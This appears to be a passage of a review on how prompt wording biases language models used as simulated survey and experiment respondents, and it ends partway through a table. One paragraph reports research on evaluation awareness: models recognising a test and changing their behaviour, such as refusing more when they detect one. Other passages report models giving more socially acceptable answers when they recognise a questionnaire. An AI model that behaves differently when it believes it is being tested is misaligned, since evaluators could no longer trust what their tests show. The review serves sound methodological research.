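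Gui and Toubia conclude that disclosure helps a model separate experimental data from irrelevant data. A simpler possibility is that the model learned that prompts with the "customer" instructions usually end in a purchase, because the Amazon records always came with those instructions. Any other instructions might have weakened that association, whether or not they mentioned an experiment. This would also explain why the model with blinded training improved from 0.233 to 0.126 when given the unblinded prompt, which it had never seen in training. Testing the model with different but uninformative instructions would help decide between the two explanations.

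### Was it the disclosure or the role?

The unblinded prompt discloses the experiment and also changes the model's role from customer to expert. The change of role alone might alter the answers, because predicting what a customer will do is a different task from playing one, and questions about other people can draw less flattering answers than questions about oneself. Gui and Toubia didn't test the two changes separately.

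Kong and colleagues tested one of the two. They kept the model in the role of a customer answering a survey, but added an introduction explaining that the study showed 40 products at 11 price levels, from 0% to 200% of the regular price, and that the researchers were varying the price. GPT-4o's demand now fell steadily, from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to around 40% at the highest. In its reasoning, the model treated a price of zero as a genuine giveaway. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also matched the human pattern only with the introduction.

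Disclosure can therefore correct the direction of the curve without a change of role. But Kong and colleagues report only the shape of the curves, not error figures, so their result can't show how much of the drop from 0.532 to 0.397 was due to disclosure. They also didn't test the expert role without disclosure. Separating the effects of role and disclosure would require testing each role with and without disclosure, using the same error measure for all four prompts.

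Economics textbooks also teach early on that demand falls as price rises. A model told that researchers are varying the price may recognize a demand study and give the expected result, much as gpt-oss-120B conformed far more often when Bose's prompt named Asch's experiment. An experiment in which people's behavior differed from the textbook prediction would be a harder test of unblinding.

### Where disclosure falls short

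Kong and colleagues applied the same method to two more complicated experiments. In one, people decide whether to buy a product of unknown quality after seeing how long they would have to wait for it. If some of the earlier customers know the quality, a long wait is a good sign, and long waits put people off less. In the other, inventors seeking funding can promise investors a bonus if the funding falls through, and inventors with good products succeed more often when they can choose whether to offer it. The table shows how many models reproduced the main human findings:

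| Experiment | Original instructions | Experiment described | Experiment described, with advice on how to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery prices | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Waiting times | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Funding bonuses | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

GPT-4o failed both of the harder tests when given only the description. In the waiting-time experiment it never bought if anyone had bought before it, and in the funding experiment it produced an effect in the wrong direction.

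The perfect scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. For the waiting-time experiment, the advice was to consider what an observable cue suggests about something unobserved and to update one's beliefs. That is nearly the hypothesis being tested, that people treat a wait as a sign of quality. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't give such direct advice in a new experiment, where nobody yet knows how people reason.

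Disclosure can also introduce its own wording bias. In an earlier version of their paper, Gui and Toubia described the whole experiment to GPT-4o mini and asked it to forecast the share of buyers at every price. This came closer to the human results than their other methods at the time, though it was still off. The forecasts changed when the researchers described two experiments, one with prices up to the regular price and one with prices above it, instead of a single experiment covering the full range. The human participants didn't know the range, so it shouldn't affect a forecast of their answers. Telling the model that the range was arbitrary didn't solve the problem. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview were more consistent, but not perfectly.

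*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes a dilemma about whether to tell the model the experiment's design. Without that information, the model may miss how the treatment is supposed to work, but with it, the model may put too much weight on features of the set-up. Accurate information about a study also doesn't necessarily help. *Bias Cascade* (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 neutral background information about the experiments it was simulating. The model scored 0.433 for reproducing human effects with the information and 0.453 without it, a difference that was not significant. This background was general, whereas Gui and Toubia's prompt stated that the treatment was random.

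A researcher using unblinding can easily check for these problems. Comparing responses to the blinded and unblinded prompts shows how much the disclosure changes the answers, and changing the stated range shows whether the model is reacting to a number that no participant saw. Asking about past purchases or race under each version of the treatment shows whether the simulated people stay the same across versions. A simulation can pass all of these checks and still get the size of the effect wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* classes prompt changes such as unblinding as heuristic repairs, in contrast to methods that use human data to correct a simulation's estimates under stated assumptions.

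## Do models give more socially acceptable answers when a prompt looks like a test?

Someone who guesses that a study is about generosity may give away more money than usual, to help the researcher or to look good. This is one reason researchers blind experiments on people. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a study's purpose demand characteristics. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of simulation studies, cites a 1959 report by Orne in which the expected effect appeared only among participants who could state the researcher's hypothesis.

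Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. People overstate how much they help others and play down controversial opinions, and they can do this without knowing what a survey is for.

A model has no reputation to protect, but it could still favor socially acceptable answers, as people do. Its training text probably includes many questionnaires with answers that make the respondents look good, so a prompt that resembles a questionnaire may bring out similar answers. Developers also train chat models to avoid offensive replies, which could bias answers on sensitive topics whether or not a prompt looks like a test. Disguising a questionnaire would reduce bias that depends on the model recognizing the questionnaire, but not bias that training has built into every answer.

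### Personality tests, one or twenty questions at a time

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested whether models' answers change as it becomes clearer that the questions come from a personality test. They used a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward negative feelings and stress). People generally prefer to score high on the first four and low on neuroticism. The models answered as themselves on a five-point scale. Each prompt held between 1 and 20 questions, and each batch went into a new chat, so a model saw either an isolated question or a large piece of the test. These are GPT-4's average scores:

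| Trait | 1 question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Shift, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | -1.11 |

The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person above roughly 88% of people. Llama 3 shifted by 0.98, and all the other models moved in the same direction.

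A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the whole shift. Salecha and colleagues wrote two versions of the test, and agreeing always raised a trait score in the first and always lowered it in the second. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points in the first version and 0.37 in the second. If the habit of agreeing increases the first shift and reduces the second by the same amount, averaging the two cancels its effect and leaves (0.76 + 0.37) / 2 ≈ 0.57 points due to social desirability. Paraphrasing the questions, changing their order and varying the temperature made little difference to the shift.

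Models may give more socially acceptable answers because they recognize the test. After five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The models that recognized the test more often tended to show more bias. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test and asked a single question, its answers shifted about as much as they did with five questions at once.

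That last result is the best evidence, because the effect of larger batches could also come from a model making its answers consistent with one another. But naming the test may cue typical results as well as the idea of being judged. The study didn't try different batch sizes on people, so it is unclear how much of the shift a good simulated subject should reproduce.

Newer models can give socially desirable answers when instructed to. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 personas with known personalities, and told each persona either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression moved every model's answers toward the desirable end of all five traits, and all 45 shifts were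 statistically significant.

Okada and colleagues then paired the same statements so that both were about equally flattering, such as one about being kind and one about being organized, and asked which was more accurate. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less well, though it also collected half as many answers. The format is promising for personality questionnaires, but the models were told to fake their answers, so the experiment can't show how often they do it unprompted.

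### Recognition and its effect on answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* that models may detect a test and adapt their answers to it. Most of the evidence concerns only whether models detect tests, not whether they then change their answers.

*The PIMMUR Principles* tested whether six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could infer each simulation's purpose from the instructions used in 576 studies of simulated groups. They were right 65.2% of the time overall and about 95% of the time for games about dividing money. In an earlier pilot on 39 papers, older models were right 50.8% of the time. Newer models may be better at spotting experiments, but the two sets of studies also differ.

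Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, questioned 14 models about a game that another team had used to study how conventions form. Two players each pick an option, gaining 100 points if their choices match and losing 50 if they don't. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Barrie and Törnberg argue that models playing this game may be reproducing published findings instead of forming their own conventions. The original team, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), accepts that contaminated training data is a challenge but denies that it explains the team's results.

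Neither kind of questioning shows that recognition affects behavior. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not have considered which experiment it was while taking part. Anyone who understands the rules of the coordination game can see, without having read any research on it, that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy.

Measuring the effect of recognition is difficult because researchers have to vary it while keeping the task the same. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports an attempt using balance theory, which predicts that relationships among three people settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". When the prompt listed who was friends with whom, 60.7% of the simulated trios were balanced, and the models often named the theory in their reasoning. When the models instead had to work out the relationships from conversation, only 34.4% were balanced.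 However, this redesign also hid information that the models needed to create balance, so recognition may explain only part of the drop.

AI safety researchers have more directly manipulated whether models recognize a test, with conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted text into models' reasoning and found that stated awareness of a test had little effect on open reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom, by contrast, found that such awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the effect of raising or lowering test awareness varied by model. These experiments mostly measured responses to harmful requests, so they don't show how much recognizing a test changes survey answers.

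### Ten questions from an election survey

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, looked for the bias in a silicon sample and tried to remove it by rewording the prompts. They used ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on topics such as refugees, racial diversity, climate change and gun regulation. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini each answered for 5,441 simulated people, the same number as in the human data. The researchers drew the simulated people's traits, such as age, race and party, at random from those of the real respondents.

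For nine of the questions, the researchers marked one end of the answer scale as socially desirable. On whether the government should spend more to help people pay for health insurance, for example, "increase" is the desirable answer, "decrease" the undesirable one and "no change" the safe one. They compared the original wording with four alternatives:

| Rewording | What changed |
|---|---|
| Neutral third person | The prompt asks how "this respondent" would answer. Four questions also have other edits, such as less evaluative words or new option labels. |
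| Reverse-coded | The question points the other way. For example, it asks for agreement that climate change is unrelated to severe weather. This was feasible for six questions. |
| Push to reason | An added instruction favors logic and evidence over emotion. |
| Request for sincerity | An added introduction asks for honest answers and promises that nobody will judge them. |

Because Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores direction, a fall in it doesn't prove that social desirability bias fell. Here is an invented example for the health insurance question:

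| | Increase | No change | Decrease | Divergence from people | Excess of "increase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | – |
| Model, original wording | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.112 | +20 points |
| Model, rewording A | 70% | 18% | 12% | 0.030 | +20 points |
| Model, rewording B | 55% | 27% | 18% | 0.002 | +5 points |

Rewording A cuts the divergence by nearly three quarters, but entirely by changing how the model divides its choices among the other answers. The model still chooses the socially desirable answer as often as before, and only rewording B reduces that bias.

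Chapala and colleagues therefore added a signed desirability gap:

*D* = (*S*(model) − *S*(people)) / *Z*

If the options have no clear order, *S* is the share of answers that choose the desirable option, and *Z* is 1. On an ordered scale, *S* is the average answer, scored so that higher numbers are more desirable, and *Z* is the distance between the scale's lowest and highest points. If a model averages 4.2 on a five-point scale and people average 3.4, the gap *D* is (4.2 − 3.4) / 4 = 0.2. A positive gap means that the model's answers are more desirable than people's. People's answers also contain some social desirability bias, and a simulation should have the same amount, which corresponds to a gap of zero.

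The researchers counted a rewording as reducing the bias on a question only if the gap was initially positive and both the gap and the divergence shrank. On income inequality, the neutral third-person version reduced GPT-4.1 mini's gap by 0.043, but it did not count because the divergence rose by 0.047, meaning the answers as a whole became less like people's.

### Which rewordings helped?

With the original wording, the average gap was positive for all three models: 0.224 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.117 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.187 for GPT-4.1 mini. The larger Llama's low figure is partly the result of errors in opposite directions canceling out. The next table ignores the sign of each gap so that they can't cancel. In each cell, the first number is the divergence and the second is the size of the gap. The top row gives the starting levels and the other rows the changes, where a minus sign is an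 improvement:

| Wording | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (levels) | 0.172 / 0.314 | 0.141 / 0.178 | 0.078 / 0.198 |
| Neutral third person, all edits | -0.026 / **-0.065** | +0.005 / +0.043 | -0.019 / -0.050 |
| Third person only | **-0.039** / **-0.064** | +0.028 / +0.029 | -0.017 / **-0.043** |
| Reverse-coded | +0.026 / +0.012 | +0.121 / +0.157 | +0.146 / +0.114 |
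| Push to reason | +0.009 / -0.051 | +0.015 / -0.018 | **+0.042** / **+0.042** |
| Request for sincerity | -0.003 / -0.043 | +0.007 / +0.020 | **+0.043** / **+0.065** |

(Bold marks changes whose 95% interval across questions excludes zero. The reverse-coded row covers six questions and the others nine.)

Most of the gains aren't in bold because the rewordings didn't help consistently enough across these nine questions to conclude that they would help on a different one. Even a small change on a single question is statistically significant, since each question has thousands of answers.

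Third-person wording without the other edits gave the most reliable improvements, on both measures for Llama 3.1 8B and on the gap for GPT-4.1 mini. But its advantage over the full set of edits is slim. For GPT-4.1 mini, the full set reduced the gap slightly more on average, and the interval for that reduction only just reached zero.

Neither version helped Llama 3.1 70B on average. On gay marriage, the model already chose "favor" less often than people did, and third-person wording widened the gap.

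The request for sincerity made GPT-4.1 mini's answers less like people's, even though survey researchers routinely use such introductions to put respondents at ease. A problem with reverse-coding was that some questions have no true opposite. For example, the original question about gender roles describes a man who works and a woman who looks after the home, while the reversed version describes a couple who share both tasks. Someone could approve of both arrangements.

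Chapala and colleagues also tested the full third-person version with GPT-4.1 mini on newer US surveys and on data from other countries. The rewording reduced the bias on the same four of eight questions in the 2020 and 2024 US surveys. With simulated Dutch, German and British respondents, it reduced the bias in all three countries on only two of ten World Values Survey questions, one about the environment versus the economy and one about having a strong leader. Researchers who want to use the rewording therefore need human answers to check it on each question.

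### Why might third-person wording work?

Changed option labels can't be the main reason, because six of the ten questions kept their original labels, and on the other four, third-person wording usually narrowed the gap without new labels. The additional edits mattered for one question, about refugees, where the full version reduced Llama 3.1 70B's divergence by 0.138 while third-person wording alone had no significant effect.

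Chapala and colleagues chose the third person partly because it might make a model less likely to treat the question as a test. Their results give this idea little support. If the models were biased because they answered as if they were being judged, a promise not to judge should have reduced the bias. For GPT-4.1 mini, the promise increased it. The researchers suggest that the promise may have drawn attention to judgment, but they didn't measure whether the models recognized the survey under any wording.

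Another possible explanation is that "How would this respondent answer?" turns role-play into prediction, as with the unblinded pricing prompts. A model predicting someone else's answer would be less likely to make it agreeable to society or to the user. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary the role independently of how much the prompt looks like a test.

The gap may also measure political lean instead of social desirability. On every question with a desirable end, left-leaning respondents also preferred that end, so a left-leaning model would have a positive gap too. The questions on drug addiction and gender roles are the best check because they divide left and right least. On drug addiction, GPT-4.1 mini had a large gap of 0.301, and the third-person version reduced both the gap and the divergence. On gender roles, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 0.240, which the same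 rewording widened. The first result supports the social desirability explanation and the second counts against it, so the check is inconclusive. Questions whose approved answer isn't political, such as whether someone gives to charity, would be more informative.

Models' answers can favor socially approved outcomes outside surveys too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted toward the side that helped the good cause.

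Training could make models favor socially acceptable answers even when they don't detect a test. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a survey method designed to hide its purpose. In one of its four experiments, people in Germany imagined being landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. Each description combined details such as occupation, hobby, children and gender, which made the focus on prejudice harder to notice. On a five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points and trans men 0.20 points lower than cisgender men.

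The base version of Llama 3.1 70B came very close, at 0.18 and 0.21 points lower. The version Meta trained further to follow instructions rated both groups 0.05 points higher. Most of the other instruction-trained models also favored trans women, but so did the base version of Mistral 7B. Later training therefore isn't the only cause. The base models also gave many invalid answers.

The same models didn't favor marginalized groups on every test. On one with ambiguous questions, such as which of two people did something when the text doesn't say, they tended to choose the stereotypical answer. Weeber and colleagues suggest that explicit words such as "trans" trigger the favorable ratings because models learned during training not to respond negatively to them. They didn't test this by changing the training. If they are right, hiding a study's purpose will do little to reduce the bias in models,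 because the words that trigger it are part of the scenario.

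## How does the description of the simulated person change the answers?

The persona is part of a prompt's wording, but human respondents never see it. If two personas give the same facts in different formats, any difference in the answers beyond chance is therefore error. If the personas give different facts, the model's answers should differ as much as the answers of the people described.

### One bus driver in three formats

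These are three common ways to describe the same invented person:

| Format | Persona |
|---|---|
| Attribute list | Age: 58. Gender: male. State: Ohio. Occupation: bus driver. Children: two, grown. Voting: most elections. |
| First-person backstory | I am a 58-year-old man from Ohio, and I drive a bus for a living. My two children have grown up. I vote in most elections. |
| Interview transcript | How old are you? I am 58. What is your gender? I am male. What is your job? I drive a bus. (And so on, with labels for the two speakers.) |

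The format of the description can also change the task. A backstory prompts the model to continue in the person's voice. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) instead listed attributes in a question about how such a person would rate the toxicity of a text, so the model's task was to predict that rating.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared nine kinds of persona prompt, combining three formats with three ways of conveying race and gender. The formats were direct address ("You are a Hispanic woman"), third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and interview. The prompts conveyed race and gender through a plain description, a category label such as "a person of gender 'female'", or a title with a surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, and answered 100 Pew survey questions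 as members of eight groups.

In free text, the prompt format could have a large effect. When a third-person prompt plainly described a Hispanic person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the prompt was in English. It never did so when the prompt used an interview format or a surname. In all five models, interviews and surnames also produced the fewest words that set a group apart from White or male personas, such as "heritage" and "resilience". But with plain descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B switched language for Hispanic personas slightly more often in interviews (12.6%) than under direct address (8.3%).

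Survey answers changed much less. For OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate of the five models, the average Wasserstein distance from human answers was 0.14 with direct address and 0.12 with an interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Replacing the plain description with a surname didn't improve the answers, and the interview lost its advantage when the persona contained only a name. The evidence for using surnames therefore comes from the free text. Surnames can also suggest unintended facts. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe French residents, including a "history enthusiast from Paris".

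Two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers on the survey questions. But the main results use token probabilities, and Llama put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single option in 88% of cases. The ranking of the models may depend heavily on this method of collecting answers.

### Is a persona better than none?

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, ran the same questions with and without a persona. They used 31 questions from the World Values Survey and the records of more than 2,300 Americans, which made over 70,000 pairs of a respondent and a question. The persona listed up to eight attributes, including age, education, income and religion. These are the shares of answers that exactly matched the real respondent's:

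| | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would match 27.3%. Neither model's change was statistically significant, and a second score that gave partial credit for near misses also didn't improve.

The persona barely changed the answers to most questions but changed a few a lot, and the largest changes tended to be in groups with few respondents. Llama 2's matches fell from 39.2% to 30.6% for people who had never had a job and rose from 32.9% to 36.2% for the least educated. Most changes within groups were not significant, so the study is better evidence that personas fail to help on average than that they harm particular groups.

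The test was also hard for personas to pass. Neither prompt template stated that the respondent lived in the US, and both models are small. Exact matching favors a model that always gives the most popular answer. If 60% of people like the bus driver oppose a plan, a model that always answers "oppose" matches 60% of them. A model that answers "oppose" in 60% of runs has the right response distribution but matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them on average.

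Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found weaknesses in the models' estimates for subgroups, which researchers often cite as a strength of silicon samples. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten US and Canadian surveys, with groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

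That result is worse than it may seem, because a model can exaggerate the difference between groups and still beat the survey average. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another, equally large group support a policy. Predicting the average of 50% for both is wrong by 5 points for each group. A model that predicts 42% and 58% exaggerates the difference but is wrong by only 3 points. A model that gets the overall average right does worse than this baseline only if it more than doubles the difference or reverses it. The models in Ratto's study must often have made errors of that kind, or misjudged the overall level of support. The baseline does have an advantage, because it is calculated from human answers, which a researcher relying entirely on simulation wouldn't have.

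Ratto found that simulations were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. In Lutz and colleagues' survey test, however, simulated answers were closest to human ones for Black personas and furthest for White ones. Which groups are simulated least accurately seems to depend on the models and questions.

### Answers that follow too closely from the persona

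People with the same profile disagree with one another, and simulated people should too. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much of this disagreement simulations reproduce. They described each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries by 31 attributes: the country, nine facts about the person's life and 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person.

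For each question, the researchers used a regression to predict answers from the attributes. They then split the variance, a measure of how widely answers spread, into a part that the attributes predict and a part that they don't. The table counts the total variance of the human answers as 1:

| | Predictable from the persona | Not predictable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
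| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

(Parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The simulated answers differed too much between profiles and too little within them, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. A researcher who checked only the total spread could easily miss this, since Gemini's total is close to the human total.

The simulated answers correlated with those of the real individuals at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. But if the attributes predict 19% of the variance in people's answers, even the best prediction of this type would correlate with individuals' answers at about √0.19 ≈ 0.44. The models captured a good part of what the attributes can predict, but the attributes leave most of the variance in people's answers unexplained.

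Repeating the questions did not restore the missing variety. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variance between runs was only 12% of the unpredictable human variance. This is stronger evidence than Gemini's results, because the researchers ran Gemini at temperature zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time.

Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variance in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to influence the answer most, much as the simulated Coca-Cola shoppers focused on the rival's price. Removing the three most influential attributes for each question cut the persona-driven variance in GPT-5-mini's answers by about half. When the researchers removed only the most influential one, the second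 most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Some of the values' influence may come from their position, because the study always put them last in the persona, right before the question.

Relying on a few attributes also makes simulated people's opinions correlate too strongly. Real people's answers to the 15 questions varied along the equivalent of nearly ten independent dimensions, while the models' answers varied along about five. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions and found the same tendency. A researcher using such a sample to study which opinions go together would overestimate how strongly they are linked.

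### Which attributes does the model need?

The attributes worth including depend on the purpose of the simulation. If it compares countries, the description needs to include the person's country. Suchecki and Florès cite a study in which adding the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from -0.03 to 0.52. But a real respondent's attributes are also personal data, and combining them makes the person easier to identify. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) calculated that four demographic details singled out 0.1% of the people in a Pew sample. Eight of their survey answers singled out 18%, and the details and answers together singled out 90%.

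Wang and colleagues tested what a person's demographic record adds when the model already has eight of that person's answers and has to predict others. They used 1,000 respondents from the Pew survey and 1,513 from the International Social Survey Programme. Eleven open-weight models received the answers with no demographic profile, with the respondent's own 15 attributes, or with the 15 attributes of a randomly chosen respondent. On the Pew survey, the researchers also tried census records, synthetic personas and shorter profiles. The value of the real record varied with the purpose:

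| Purpose | Did the person's own profile help? | Could another profile replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict individual answers | A little | No |
| Estimate the overall response distribution | Yes | Mostly |
| Compare groups | Yes, most of all | No |

A pollster who wants only overall shares could thus give an open-weight model a census record and keep the respondent's own record private.

Wang and colleagues also used the random profiles to trace where simulated group differences come from. For example, a model might receive a Democrat's earlier answers with a Republican's profile. The researchers could then sort the predictions by the respondent's real party or by the party in the prompt. Across the attributes they studied, more group differences appeared when they sorted by the profile in the prompt, a pattern they call label-following. Silicon samples are often checked by whether they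 reproduce known differences between groups. Label-following weakens this check because a model can pass it by responding mostly to the label and making little use of the other information about the person.

### Do differences between groups grow or shrink?

One explanation for many of these results is that models treat an attribute named in the prompt as something the answer has to express. A model told to play a Hispanic woman writes about heritage because the prompt gives no other details about her. If models generally work this way, differences between groups should grow and variety within groups should shrink.

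The European results are consistent with both points. So is the finding that giving a surname, which only hints at a person's background, led to fewer stereotyped words than describing the background explicitly. Smith reported exaggerated group differences in Pew's digital twins, and Ratto found that models widened differences by education, sex, and race or ethnicity on some questions.

In Wang and colleagues' study, however, the simulated groups were too similar, even when the model had each person's record. The models preserved differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin, and larger models made them too. Ratto also found that models understated differences on some topics. On certain questions, they erased differences in people's access to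 services, which is a circumstance rather than an attitude. The models rarely got right which groups differed most.

Models are better at predicting the direction of a group difference than its size. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained an open-weight model on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. On the kinds of surveys it was trained on, the model got the direction right 84% of the time, about the same as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. This score doesn't measure size, so a model could get every direction right and still predict differences that are twice or half as large as the real ones.

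The cue explanation is compatible with some compression if a cue affects answers only when the model connects it to the question. Caring about nature is clearly relevant to climate change, while a person's religion may suggest little about their views on the tax system. The eight earlier answers in Wang and colleagues' prompts may also have reduced the influence of the demographic labels.

The way researchers collect answers could matter as well. Suppose a model gives a 55% probability of supporting a policy for one group and 45% for another. Researchers who read the probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, find a difference of 10 points. Researchers who take the most likely answer, as Suchecki and Florès in effect did with Gemini, find a difference of 100 points, because everyone in the first group supports the policy and nobody in the second does. If the difference between the human groups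 is 30 points, the first method understates it and the second overstates it, even though the model is the same. Collecting answers both ways for the same personas and questions would show how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the method.

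## How can researchers tell which part of a prompt moved the answer?

Changing one detail of a prompt shows whether the answer changes, but not always why. When a question ends with "Answer yes or no", a model that replies "yes" is at once agreeing with the question, using the word "yes" and picking the option printed first. A researcher has to vary these separately to find out which of them led to the answer.

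Researchers can separate the effects of different parts of a prompt with a crossed design, also called a full factorial design, which runs every combination of the features under study. Two option orders and two sets of labels make four prompts, with each order appearing equally often with each set of labels. Any average difference between the orders therefore can't come from the labels. The Moral Machine simulations that Oh and Demberg re-examined lacked this balance, so a tendency to pick the first option looked like a preference for saving more lives.

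### "No" to both questions

Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses this scenario to illustrate how a language model can answer "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" These answers contradict each other, because the first means not helping and the second means helping.

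If a researcher asked only the first question, a "no" would have at least two possible explanations. The model may prefer to do nothing, which psychologists call omission bias, or it may lean toward the word "no". The second question distinguishes them because "no" there means leaving the call, so omission bias would favor "yes".

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found both biases. They compared models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with three samples of 285 to 491 people. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the "yes" and "no" versions averaged 4.6 points for people, according to 404 Media, and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across four models.

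Training for chat is a likely cause of omission and yes-no biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had strong biases of both kinds, while the version without chat training did not, and neither did Centaur, a model trained on human answers from psychology experiments.

The human gap that models should match may not be zero. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, describe a general human tendency to say "yes", but most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested leaned toward "no".

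### Separating stance from pull

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) divides the yes-no bias into parts. The study tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, with nearly all the dilemmas worded exactly as in Cheung and colleagues' materials. The basic pair of prompts differs in one word, asking either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" an act that breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit.

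Let *p*₊ be the share of answers that favor the act when "yes" means favoring it, and *p*₋ the share that favor the act when "no" means favoring it. Two simple formulas then separate what the model seems to think from how the question pulls it:

- Stance: *z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1
- Pull toward "yes": *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

For example, suppose a model says "yes" 80% of the time when asked whether it approves of an act and 70% of the time when asked whether it opposes the act. The 30% of "no" answers to the second question favor the act, so *p*₊ = 0.8 and *p*₋ = 0.3. The stance is 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1 on a scale from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favor), so the model is almost undecided. The pull is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which means it is strongly inclined to say "yes". A researcher who asked only the first question would report 80% support, and one who asked only the second would report 30%.

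The earlier check on Braun's counts used the same arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B's two "yes" shares added up to 126%, a pull of +0.26.

The formula could mistake neutrality for a pull toward "no", because "approve" and "oppose" aren't perfect opposites and someone with no view could truthfully say "no" to both. Huang replies that the models nearly always took a side when they answered in their own words. The pull toward "no" also fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", although the verbs stayed the same. If the models had been neutral, new labels should have made little difference.

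### Word, position and verdict

A pull of 0.5 toward "yes" could still come from the word, its position or the act of agreeing. Huang's first step is a 2×2 design, which crosses the two verbs with the two printed orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". Continuing the invented example:

| Printed order | "Yes" to "approve" | "Yes" to "oppose" | Stance | Pull toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
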